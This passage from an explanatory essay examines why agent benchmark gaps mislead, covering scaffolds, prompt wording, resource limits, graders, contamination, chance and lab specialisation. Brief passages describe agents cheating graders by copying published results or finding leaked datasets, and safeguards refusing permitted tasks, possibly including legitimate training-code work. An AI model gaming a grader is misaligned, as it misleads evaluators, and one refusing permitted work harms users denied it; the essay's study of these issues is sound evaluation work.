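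The intervals are wide because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on just one benchmark. On USACO, 13 models produced only 14 pairings, so only one model ran in both scaffolds and the estimate depends heavily on the analysis's starting assumptions. The leaderboard also typically compares a general-purpose scaffold with one that specialists built for the benchmark. As the previous section described, the general-purpose scaffold barely worked with several OpenAI models on bug fixing. Such failures enlarge the estimated interaction, and the rankings from two mature scaffolds would probably agree more.

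### A ceiling that more tasks cannot lift

Adding tasks to a benchmark would do little to improve a weak ranking. The last column of the table shows that even with unlimited tasks, no benchmark's reliability would rise by more than 0.10. More tasks average out the luck of which tasks are in the test, but not the advantage of a scaffold that suits one model, because every task uses the same scaffold.

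For a ranking meant to hold across benchmarks and scaffolds, reliability with unlimited tasks is

*ceiling = M / (M + MB/b + MS/s + MBS/(b × s))*

*M* is the variance in general ability, *MB* the model–benchmark interaction, *MS* the model–scaffold interaction, and *MBS* the part of the model–scaffold interaction that is specific to one benchmark. There are *b* benchmarks and *s* scaffolds.

Suppose *M* is 1, *MB* and *MS* are each 0.5, and *MBS* is zero. With one benchmark and one scaffold, the ceiling is 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, and adding more tasks would not raise it. Using either four benchmarks or four scaffolds raises the ceiling to 0.62, and using four of each raises it to 0.80.

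The leaderboard estimates give similar values. Squaring the standard deviations in the earlier table gives variances of 0.61 for *M*, 0.27 for *MB*, 0.13 for *MS* and 0.30 for *MBS*, so the ceiling for one benchmark and one scaffold is 0.46. It rises to 0.76 with nine benchmarks and one scaffold, and to 0.85 with nine benchmarks and two scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues report almost the same gain from adding benchmarks while keeping the number of tasks fixed, from 0.44 when all the tasks come from one benchmark to 0.75 when they come from all nine.

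Adding benchmarks reduces noise more than adding scaffolds because it averages out both each model's strengths on particular benchmarks and the part of the model–scaffold interaction that changes from one benchmark to the next, which is the larger part. The same pattern appears in a second dataset, the Harbor Index, which has nine models in four scaffolds.

### Checking the ranking against other benchmarks

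To test whether their statistical estimates of general ability predicted results outside the analysis, Hardy and colleagues compared them with four outside benchmarks, using Kendall's τ. τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.8 means the rankings agree on 90% of pairs. When an outside benchmark overlapped with one on the leaderboard, they removed the leaderboard benchmark and recalculated the estimates.

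| Outside benchmark | Models | τ with average leaderboard score | τ with estimated general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 (calling tools) | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 20 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Average | | 0.46 | 0.79 |

The estimated ability agreed with about 89% of pairs and the simple average with about 73%. The estimated ability did better on all four benchmarks, but the difference was not statistically significant on any single benchmark, and three of the comparisons use only six or seven models.

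Some of the improvement probably has little to do with scaffolds. Most models on the leaderboard did not attempt every benchmark, so a simple average favours models that attempted the easier ones. The estimated ability also corrects for this. The check is still good evidence that a model's advantage across several benchmarks and scaffolds carries over to new tests, but it does not show that an advantage on one benchmark in one scaffold would.

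### Three models, three scaffolds and 642 tasks

The leaderboard lacks many combinations of model and scaffold, which makes it hard to estimate how the two interact. A cleaner design runs every model in every scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) does this for three open-weight models, at their highest reasoning settings, on a repaired version of the bug-fixing benchmark from the previous section. The scaffold mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such time limit.

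| Scaffold | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Inkling | Kimi's lead over GLM | GLM's lead over Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 97.5% | 95.6% | 89.9% | 1.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Pi | 96.0% | 96.6% | 84.1% | −0.6 points | 12.5 points |
| OpenCode | 97.7% | 96.4% | 91.6% | 1.3 points | 4.8 points |

Differences between runs on the same task accounted for 65% of the variation in whether a run passed or failed, and differences between tasks accounted for 31.7%. Models accounted for 2.65%, scaffolds for 0.29%, and the interaction between the two for 0.36%. These figures suggest that the scaffold makes almost no difference.

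Yet GLM's lead over Inkling more than doubles in Pi. This is unlikely to be luck, since Inkling's solve rate was 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode, with a 95% interval from 4.7 to 10.2. On the 51 hardest tasks, GLM's lead over Inkling is 14 tasks in mini-swe-agent, 23 in Pi and 12 in OpenCode. Kimi and GLM also swap places in Pi, but their scores are so close that chance could explain it.

An interaction between model and scaffold that accounts for 0.36% of the variance can still double a gap between models, because that percentage describes single attempts. Whether a single attempt succeeds depends mostly on the task and on luck. A benchmark score averages 642 attempts, which removes nearly all the variation due to those two factors. In the average scores, the model accounts for about 80% of the variation, the scaffold for 9% and the interaction for 11%.

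The shares are much the same for single attempts in the leaderboard data. In a simpler version of their analysis, Hardy and colleagues attribute about 33% of the variation to the task within its benchmark, 3% to the model and 2% to the scaffold. The two studies therefore have very similar percentages, even though one seems to dismiss scaffolds and the other warns about them.

### The τ-bench grid

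*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* is the study from the first section in which one scaffold tripled Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead over Claude Haiku 4.5. The full grid also includes GPT-4o. These are the numbers of tasks solved, out of 15 retail customer-service tasks in τ-bench:

| Scaffold | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
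| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o ties with Sonnet in Act and comes last in ReAct, so the ranking depends on the scaffold. The scaffold explains 3.7 times as much of the variance in scores as the model does. Most of that comes from ReAct, which was the worst scaffold for all three models, and a drop they all share is little evidence about which model should win.

The tripled gap is weak evidence of an interaction between model and scaffold. When the researchers ran Sonnet in the tool-calling scaffold a second time, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11. That score would put it three tasks ahead of Haiku, the same lead as in few-shot. The few-shot scaffold may also have a problem of its own. It shows the model worked examples, and in τ-bench's airline tasks, some of those examples overlap with the test. The grid uses retail tasks, and it isn't known whether their examples overlap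 too.

### A reversal on medical tasks

*MedicalHarness* tested five models in five scaffolds, running each combination three times on 107 tasks. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and run-to-run variation for 18%. No scaffold was best for every model.

In the study, Gemma 4 beat GPT-OSS-120B in Codex but lost to it in Claude Code on tasks that require moving between hospital websites. Gemma succeeded on 11% of these tasks in Codex and 10% in Claude Code, while GPT-OSS succeeded on none in Codex and 26% in Claude Code. In Codex, GPT-OSS passed none of the intermediate checks and used about a fortieth as much text as in Claude Code, so it seems to have stopped almost immediately.

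Failing to finish explains many of the other differences too. On the study's calculation and record-search tasks, the share of a given model's attempts that produced an answer varied by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds. On questions that the model answered in every scaffold, its average score usually varied by only 2 to 6 points. The interactions between model and scaffold on these tasks therefore came mostly from models failing to deliver an answer in one scaffold, rather than reasoning worse there.

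### Score for a given price

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at MIT find the largest role for the scaffold, using data from the same leaderboard as Hardy's study. They examined how well systems perform for what they cost. The benchmark and the logarithm of the cost explained about 52% of the variation in scores, measured in log-odds. Adding the scaffold's identity improved the prediction more than adding the model's identity. In the strongest cases, switching from the general-purpose scaffold to a specialist one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price.

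This doesn't mean that scaffolds matter more than models for accuracy. Stronger models usually cost more, so an analysis that accounts for cost removes part of the difference between models. Such an analysis also counts the benefits that a scaffold gives to every model, which don't change their ranking.

Token use seems to depend more on the scaffold than accuracy does. In the bug-fixing experiment by Dan and colleagues, Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every scaffold. Kimi's efficiency advantage over GLM therefore doubled in Pi, although Kimi's accuracy hardly changed.

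Gundlach and colleagues also compared rankings by accuracy alone. On GAIA, Kendall's τ between the two scaffolds was only 0.17, meaning that about 58% of model pairs kept the same order under both. The scaffold from Hugging Face's Open Deep Research project improved some models and made others worse. On ScienceAgentBench, by contrast, the specialist scaffold improved every model and made it cheaper to run.

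In their results for CORE-Bench Hard, model rankings in the specialist scaffold, CORE-Agent, correlated negatively with those in Claude Code, even though Hardy's study found the best agreement between scaffolds on this benchmark. The likely reason is that Claude Code ran with Claude models, and a correlation among a few similar models can easily be negative by chance. Hardy's estimate draws on 34 models of very different strength.

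### Why the studies seem to disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears when all the results are made comparable. The next table leaves out variation between tasks and, where the study measured it separately, between repeated runs, which leaves the variation in average scores on a benchmark. The last column is the model's share divided by the sum of the model's and the interaction's shares. It estimates how strongly models' scores in one scaffold would correlate with their scores in another.

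| Study | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Expected correlation between scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | 80% | 9% | 11% | 0.88 |
| *MedicalHarness* | 71% | 15% | 15% | 0.83 |
| Hardy and colleagues | 36% | 46% | 18% | 0.67 |
| *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* | 19% | 70% | 11% | 0.65 |

The scaffold's share ranges from 9% to 70%, which is why the studies' results look so different. But the interaction's share, which determines whether the order can change, is between 11% and 18% in all four studies. If scores follow bell curves, the correlations in the last column mean that two randomly chosen models would keep their order in a new scaffold 72% to 84% of the time. The figure for the τ-bench grid is especially rough because its interaction includes all the random variation from single attempts.

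The result depends heavily on how far apart the models are in performance. Inkling is far behind the other two models in the bug-fixing experiment, and that gap accounts for most of the 80% share attributed to the choice of model. Without Inkling, the interaction between model and scaffold is larger than the difference between the two remaining models, although much of it could be noise. The same range restriction weakens correlations between benchmarks. Starace's GAIA experiment fits this pattern, since a different one of its three strong models came first in each of the three scaffolds on the harder questions.

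The kind of scaffold matters at least as much. Mini-swe-agent, Pi and OpenCode are all working tools for programmers, while the leaderboard includes pairings that hardly function. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a study of safety tests, reports the most extreme interaction. One of its scaffolds splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers, but it usually removed the multiple-choice options the copies needed. On a test of whether models flatter the user, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so the gap between them moved by 35.6 points. The scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes across the whole study, which shows that a small overall effect can hide a very large one on a single pair of models.

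The evidence on open-ended research tasks is thinner, but it suggests that the order of models stays stable when the scaffold changes. Of the benchmarks on the leaderboard, CORE-Bench Hard had the best agreement between scaffolds. The three models in *Beyond Final Scores* also kept the same order on AI research-and-development tasks in all three scaffold settings.

### What this means for one lead on one task

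The leaderboard estimates can also show how much a change of scaffold matters compared with a change of task. Suppose A and B reproduced the paper in the same scaffold, and A's lead of 0.82 in log-odds involved no luck. If they are a random pair from the leaderboard's population, the chance that A would still lead is roughly:

| What changes | Chance that A still leads |
|---|---|
| The scaffold only | 70% |
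| The task, within the same benchmark | 63% |
| The task and the benchmark | 56% |
| The task, the benchmark and the scaffold | 55% |

These percentages are uncertain because the estimates behind them have wide intervals, and the comparison between rows is more reliable than any single figure. If only the scaffold changes, A is still a moderate favourite. On a different kind of task, A is barely a favourite, and keeping the old scaffold raises its chance of leading by only about one percentage point. The shared scaffold matters for judging whether A's model is really better at reproducing papers, but how the model does on other tasks matters much more for predicting who will lead on other work.

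## What else can produce a gap on a single task?

Agent A can beat agent B by 20 points in the same scaffold even if A's model is no better at research. B may have misread an unclear instruction, run out of memory or submitted a correct answer that the grader rejected. A's training data may have included the answers, or A may have been lucky. Testing both agents under identical conditions does not remove these causes, because the same instruction or limit can hamper one model more than another.

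### The wording of the task

Benchmark designers often test their instructions on a model and revise them until it does what they intended. The final wording clears up that model's misunderstandings, but another model may have different ones.

Researchers can measure this by tuning a prompt on one model and giving it to others. Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed did so with small models on coding tasks in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026). The tuned prompts helped the models they came from and, in some cases, other models. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average on a test of whether one statement follows from another. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), borrowed prompts helped on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 pairings, hurt in 16 and made no difference in two.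 A borrowed prompt therefore helps some models and hurts others, and its average effect can be small.

The effect can be much larger when the prompt leaves out something that only one of the models needs. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks with the standard HELM prompts and with better ones. On 1,000 medical calculations, OpenAI's o3 Mini scored 34.0% with the standard prompt and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0%. That prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, which o3 Mini does anyway. The 13-point gap disappeared when each model had its best prompt, with Claude scoring 35.3% and o3 Mini 34.7%.

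Better prompts changed the rankings on five of the seven benchmarks, but they didn't always narrow gaps. On GPQA, the best model's lead over the next grew from 0.6 to 4.3 points. Almost all the average improvement came from asking models to reason, and more elaborate tuning added only 0.1 points. Newer models usually reason without being asked, so this problem has probably become less common. Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings for OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA and got scores from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce with 198 questions.

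Newer models can still lose many points to a missing definition. Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, gave models documents about 50 real product and policy changes and asked for one of five recommendations: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. The original prompt did not define these options. The researchers then added definitions and a warning against hedging:

| Model | Original prompt | With definitions |
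|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 62% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 66% |

With the original prompt, the small fine-tuned model beat all three frontier models by a statistically significant margin. When the prompt included definitions, no significant difference remained, although 50 cases are too few to rule out a moderate one. In a separate test on 11 cases, the fine-tuned model scored 73% with its usual prompt and 0% with a generic one. With the generic prompt, models gave recommendations such as "rollback" that were not among the five options, so the scoring program counted them as wrong.

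That last result partly reflects how the answers were graded. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that strict answer matching produces much of the sensitivity to wording that earlier studies reported. They gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt and graded the answers in two ways. On a school science test, the first method used only the probabilities that a model assigned to the answer options, and Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model instead judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. For four open models, the average rank correlation between wordings rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

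Their argument is weaker for harder questions. On GPQA, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human graders also checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA questions, each worded 12 ways, and the 12 answers were all right or all wrong for only 52% of the questions. The models were small and two of the findings rest on few questions, but wording seems to affect more than the format of an answer.

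If the wording of the task explains agent B's lower score, B's failures should come from the same misunderstanding. For example, B may have reproduced the paper's results but saved them in a file the grader doesn't open. A clearer instruction would then remove most of the gap.

### Limits on tokens, time and memory

A limit lowers an agent's score only if the agent reaches it. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four open models with seven different caps on answer length. On school maths problems with a cap of 256 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6%. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS scored 92.3% and no other model exceeded 80.2%.

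The share of unfinished answers can reveal this kind of gap. Even at the highest cap of 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B hit the cap on 59.7% of GPQA questions, while Llama hit it on 0.5%. It also helps to compare models only on the questions they all finished. On competition maths at the highest cap, GPT-OSS led overall, but Qwen led on the questions that all four models finished. Those questions tend to be easier, however, so this comparison can't show which model would lead without a cap.

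Frontier agents have far larger budgets and can still exceed them. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Sonnet sometimes ran out of time or exceeded the length limit on a single response, and the evaluators had not turned on a setting that allows longer responses. That setting could explain part of any gap between the two models.

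Warning an agent about its budget may not help. Ramp Labs, the research group of a finance software company, showed coding agents a running count of the tokens they had left. The agents never mentioned the count in over 14,000 messages, and their token use did not change. An agent that works slowly will probably keep the same pace until the limit stops it.

Some agents may also benefit more than others from the same budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. The setup included compaction and let the models submit more than one answer. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets, so their lead over older ones grew. *More compute, more capability*, a summary from the researchers' employer, the UK AI Security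 Institute, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on software tasks by about 25%. On a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. An agent reproducing a paper can do this, so the size of A's lead on that task may depend heavily on the token budget. A lead that appears only with a large budget can still reflect real ability, but it may not help a buyer who can afford only short runs.

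Time limits can also produce a gap, because they penalise a model whose servers produce text slowly. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under the normal limits, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). It scored 92.1% when Anthropic used the benchmark maintainers' latest corrections to faulty tasks and extended the time limit to four hours, about four times the original. Anthropic made both changes at once, so the longer limit accounts for an unknown part of the 10-point gain.

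An evaluator may also change the time limit or the available software between one model and the next. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects that took people 29 hours on average. The first agents had one hour and machines that lacked much of the relevant software. The evaluators extended the time and added software before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, so its score is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

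#### The machine

Unlike token limits, memory limits can affect one strategy and spare another. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Segato, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic that varied only the computing resources available to an agent. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. At first, Anthropic's system treated this amount as a hard limit and shut down any container (the isolated environment where the agent works) that exceeded it, even briefly. The benchmark's own leaderboard was more lenient.

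Anthropic then ran the same model, scaffold and tasks with six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit. Across that range, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of attempts to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. Raising the limit to three times the recommended resources cut infrastructure failures to 2.1% but barely changed the success rate, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Going from there to no limit cut infrastructure failures by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4, because the agent could now use methods that had previously been impossible.

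In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some agents begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which exhausts the memory under a strict limit. Others write the mathematics themselves with the standard tools, which needs much less memory. If agent A writes the mathematics itself and agent B installs the packages, A has a lead under a strict limit that disappears on a machine with more memory.

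The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. Segato recommends scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the evaluators have matched and documented the resources. These experiments used only Anthropic's models and measured changes in one model's score rather than in the gap between two companies' models. Hardware alone is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap on tasks like these, but reproducing a machine-learning paper may need far more memory than fixing a bug. The run's logs should show whether the system stopped B for exceeding its memory.

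The software used to connect to a model can affect its score more than the hardware does. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and a standard one that many companies support. According to Brand and Burnham, OpenAI's models had web search and a tool for running code on GDPval, a benchmark of office work, while the evaluators tested Claude through its public website. A gap between OpenAI's models and Claude on GDPval is therefore partly due to differences between the products rather than the models themselves.

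### Graders, refusals and cheating

Faulty tasks are common even in respected benchmarks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some instructions were too restrictive, some grading programs checked the wrong things, and some tasks had stopped working because outside software had changed. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.958, so these defects affected the size of gaps more than the order of the agents. Defects partly average out over a whole benchmark, but on a single task one faulty check can decide the result.

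Open-ended work is harder to grade because a program can't compare it with a correct answer. A person or model has to judge it, and may score it higher for a confident tone, neat formatting or a familiar style. Brand and Burnham say it's unclear how far GDPval's human experts judged the work as a paying customer would, rather than by its appearance. A third-party version of GDPval uses Gemini 3 Pro to compare two models' work directly, and any stylistic bias in its grading could repeatedly favour the same model.

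Swapping the judge is one way to look for such a bias. Hua and colleagues did this on the science test and found almost identical scores from a GPT judge and a Gemini judge, neither of which noticeably favoured its own company's models. But these judges were given the correct answers, which left little room for subjective judgement. In the *Augur* study, Claude Opus 4.8 helped decide the correct labels and was also one of the models tested. It still scored well below Claude Sonnet 5 with the better prompt, so it did not obviously benefit.

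Refusals can look like failures of ability in a table of scores. If a model refuses four of 40 tasks because a safeguard mistakes them for something dangerous, and it would have solved two of them, its score falls by 5 percentage points. Refusals were common enough on Terminal-Bench that its maintainers removed two tasks because of them, and they remain one of the main sources of errors in version 4.0.

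Refusals may be especially likely to affect research-style tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentions safeguards that apply to the development of frontier language models. These could plausibly cover a request to speed up training code, although there is no published measurement of how much this affects scores. A refusal is easy to recognise in a transcript, but whether it should count against the agent depends on the question being asked. A buyer who needs the work done cannot use a model that refuses, even though the refusal is not evidence that the model lacks the skill.

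A grader can also accept work that it should reject. An agent cheats if it passes the grader without producing the result the task requires. In the paper reproduction, agent A would be cheating if it copied the published numbers into its results file without running the experiments. Finding a faster way to run them would be legitimate, even if the task's designers had not thought of it.

Epoch AI warns that errors in a test environment can let agents cheat, especially agents with web access. An agent may find the original dataset or a site that has copied part of the problem, so evaluators have to keep updating their blocklists. If A cheats and B does not, A's lead will reappear only where the grader has a similar weakness. Running A's submitted code on a clean machine, without the published results, would show whether it reproduces the paper.

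### Answers in the training data

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data include a benchmark's questions or answers. The model can then score well by recalling them. Training on a discussion of the same paper or a nearly identical programming exercise can also help. Contamination can happen by accident, unlike deliberate training for one kind of work, which the next section covers.

Contamination can change the gap between agents because developers collect different training data and stop collecting at different times. Agent A's model may have been trained on a public repository with code for the paper, while B's training data ended a month before the repository appeared. If contamination affects all models equally, it raises their scores without necessarily changing the gap.

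Developers can look for contamination by removing suspicious tasks or rewriting them. *Section 6*, a summary of the capability results in the Mythos Preview system card, describes both methods. Anthropic used progressively stricter thresholds to filter out SWE-bench tasks that the models might have memorised. Pass rates stayed about the same, and Mythos Preview stayed ahead of the other models. On CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the original questions and 85.1% on rewritten ones. If it had memorised the originals, it should have scored higher on those.

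Every model did slightly better on the rewritten chart questions, which may be easier than the originals. That could hide a small benefit from memorisation, so the chart result is weaker evidence than it looks. Comparing the gap between two models on the original and rewritten questions is a more useful test of whether memorisation contributes to it. Anthropic left out another visual benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because many of its images were in the training data and equally difficult replacements were hard to make.

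Private tasks offer better protection against contamination. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) has 100 software tasks written by experienced engineers, 24 of them public and 76 private. If one model led on the public tasks but not on the private ones, contamination would be a likely reason, though with only 24 public tasks the difference could easily be due to chance. Terminal-Bench removes tasks when their solutions become public, including two in the latest version.

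A model can also score higher because its training data includes information about a task's outcome, even if it doesn't include the task itself. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of GDPval tasks require work from the standpoint of a past date, such as an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model trained on later data may already have information about what happened, an advantage that would not carry over to a forecast of next year's market.

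### Luck, and the gaps people notice

Suppose two agents each attempt 40 tasks once, and one solves 24 (60%) while the other solves 18 (45%). The 15-point gap looks substantial. If each task is an independent trial, the standard error of the gap is

*√(0.60 × 0.40 / 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 40) = 0.110*

or 11 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 15, from about −7 to +37 points. The data are compatible with a very large lead and with a small lead for the other agent. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would take about 750 tasks.

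The interval can be narrower when both agents attempt the same tasks and tend to solve the same ones. If both agents solved the same 16 tasks, only the leader solved another eight, and only its rival solved another two, the interval would run from about 0 to 30 points. Two equally good agents would split those last ten tasks at least that unevenly about 11% of the time.

An agent's score depends on luck in its attempts as well as in the choice of tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts at tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points from one run of the benchmark to another. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so on 40 similar tasks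 the same randomness would produce a standard deviation of at least 1.5 × √(500/40) = 5.3 points for each agent.

Agent A's original 20-point lead is less certain than it would be if the 100 requirements were independent, because one early mistake in a paper reproduction can cause many later requirements to fail. With independent requirements, the 95% interval would extend about 14 points on either side of the gap. If the requirements instead came in 20 groups of five that always passed or failed together, the interval would extend about 30 points on either side and include zero.

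Even this interval is too optimistic if someone chose the comparison because the gap was large. If two equally good models each solve 50% of tasks in the long run, and we compare them on 20 benchmarks of 40 tasks each, the standard error of each gap is 11.2 points. The largest of the 20 gaps, in either direction, is on average about 2.15 standard errors, or 24 points. The chance of a gap of at least 20 points is about 9% on any one benchmark and about 86% on at least one of the 20.

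Comparing many models can also produce a gap by chance. If seven equally good models each attempted the same 40 tasks, the best would beat the worst by about 21 points on average. With 100 tasks, the average gap would be at most 14 points. The best and worst of the seven models in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* differed by 35 points, so their ranking can't be just luck, but the difference between the top two was not statistically significant.

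Companies can also choose which results to publish. Kearns cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that selective reporting had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between models' answers. A reader who sees only the published result cannot tell how many comparisons were behind it.

Selection exaggerates real differences too. Suppose A's model is truly 5 points better than B's on all 20 benchmarks. A's largest lead would average about 26 points, but the best forecast for A's lead on a new run of that benchmark would be 5 points.

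## Can a lab train a model to excel in one area only?

Suppose agent A also leads in a second scaffold, the grader made no mistakes, and repeated runs give similar results. The lead is then due to A's model, but if it comes from specialised training, it may still be a poor predictor of performance on other work. The less that training for one kind of work improves a model at others, the narrower such a lead will be.

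### "Claudiness"

If labs specialise, a large table of benchmark scores should show patterns that reflect it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after Google released Gemini 3, looks for such patterns with a principal component analysis of the data behind the ECI. The author kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. For models run at several reasoning settings, the author used the best score on each benchmark.

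The analysis needs a complete table, but many scores were still missing. The author filled each gap by averaging the log-odds of the five most similar models' scores, giving closer matches more weight. For example, with only two similar models that scored 30% and 60% on the missing benchmark, and twice the weight on the first, the average log-odds would be −0.43 and the model would receive a score of 39%.

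The first component accounted for about half the variance. All its weights were positive and fairly even, so it is close to a plain average of the benchmarks, and the author calls it general capability. These are the largest weights in the second component:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Jobs in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a desktop computer | 0.37 |
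| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level maths | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting how objects in a picture will move | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

A model ranks high on this component if it does better on the first four benchmarks, and worse on the last three, than expected from its general level. The author first described the pattern as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math?" A colleague identified it as Claude's. The five highest-ranked models were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI and included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

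The analysis had no information about who made each model, so such a clean split between two companies is unlikely to be pure noise. But the component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis, which compares the result with random tables, and the way missing scores were filled in may have strengthened it. A Claude model's nearest neighbours are probably often other Claude models, so if it had no OSWorld score, it may have been given one based largely on theirs. That would count the same lab profile twice. The comparison with random tables does not correct for this unless those tables had similar gaps, filled in the same way.

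The author links the component to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. The weights fit that explanation only loosely, since the weight for SWE-bench Verified is not among the largest. In this table, "Claudiness" reflects operating computers and completing office tasks more than fixing bugs.

### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

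AI systems have been narrow at some times and general at others. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models, by contrast, were trained only to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text, yet they beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

The two explanations predict nearly the same thing on ordinary benchmarks, because labs train for most of what those benchmarks measure. They differ on unusual tasks. Here is what each, in its pure form, implies for agent A's lead of 0.82 in log-odds:

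| Next task | Deep | Contingent |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing other papers | A leads by about 0.82 | A leads by about 0.82 |
| Common work that both labs trained for | A leads by about 0.82 | Depends on each lab's investment in that work |
| An unusual task that neither lab trained for | A leads by about 0.82 | Either agent may lead |

The author treats Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent world. Labs' heavy spending on specialised training tasks for particular industries may be stronger evidence, though they might spend this much even if the training also transfers well to other work.

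A more direct test would check whether scores on an unusual task, with no answers in the training data, correlate with general capability. However, outsiders don't know what labs trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which biases the selection. The picture-based intelligence test that Haznitrama and colleagues used is perhaps the closest to such a test so far. Its near-zero correlation with standard benchmarks favours the contingent explanation, but might come from poor vision alone.

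### Strengths in maths and software

Epoch AI now publishes separate capability scores for maths and software, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. For each score, it keeps the benchmarks' difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the model's capability using only benchmarks from that domain. A model with a maths score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well at maths as we would expect from a model with a general score of 160.

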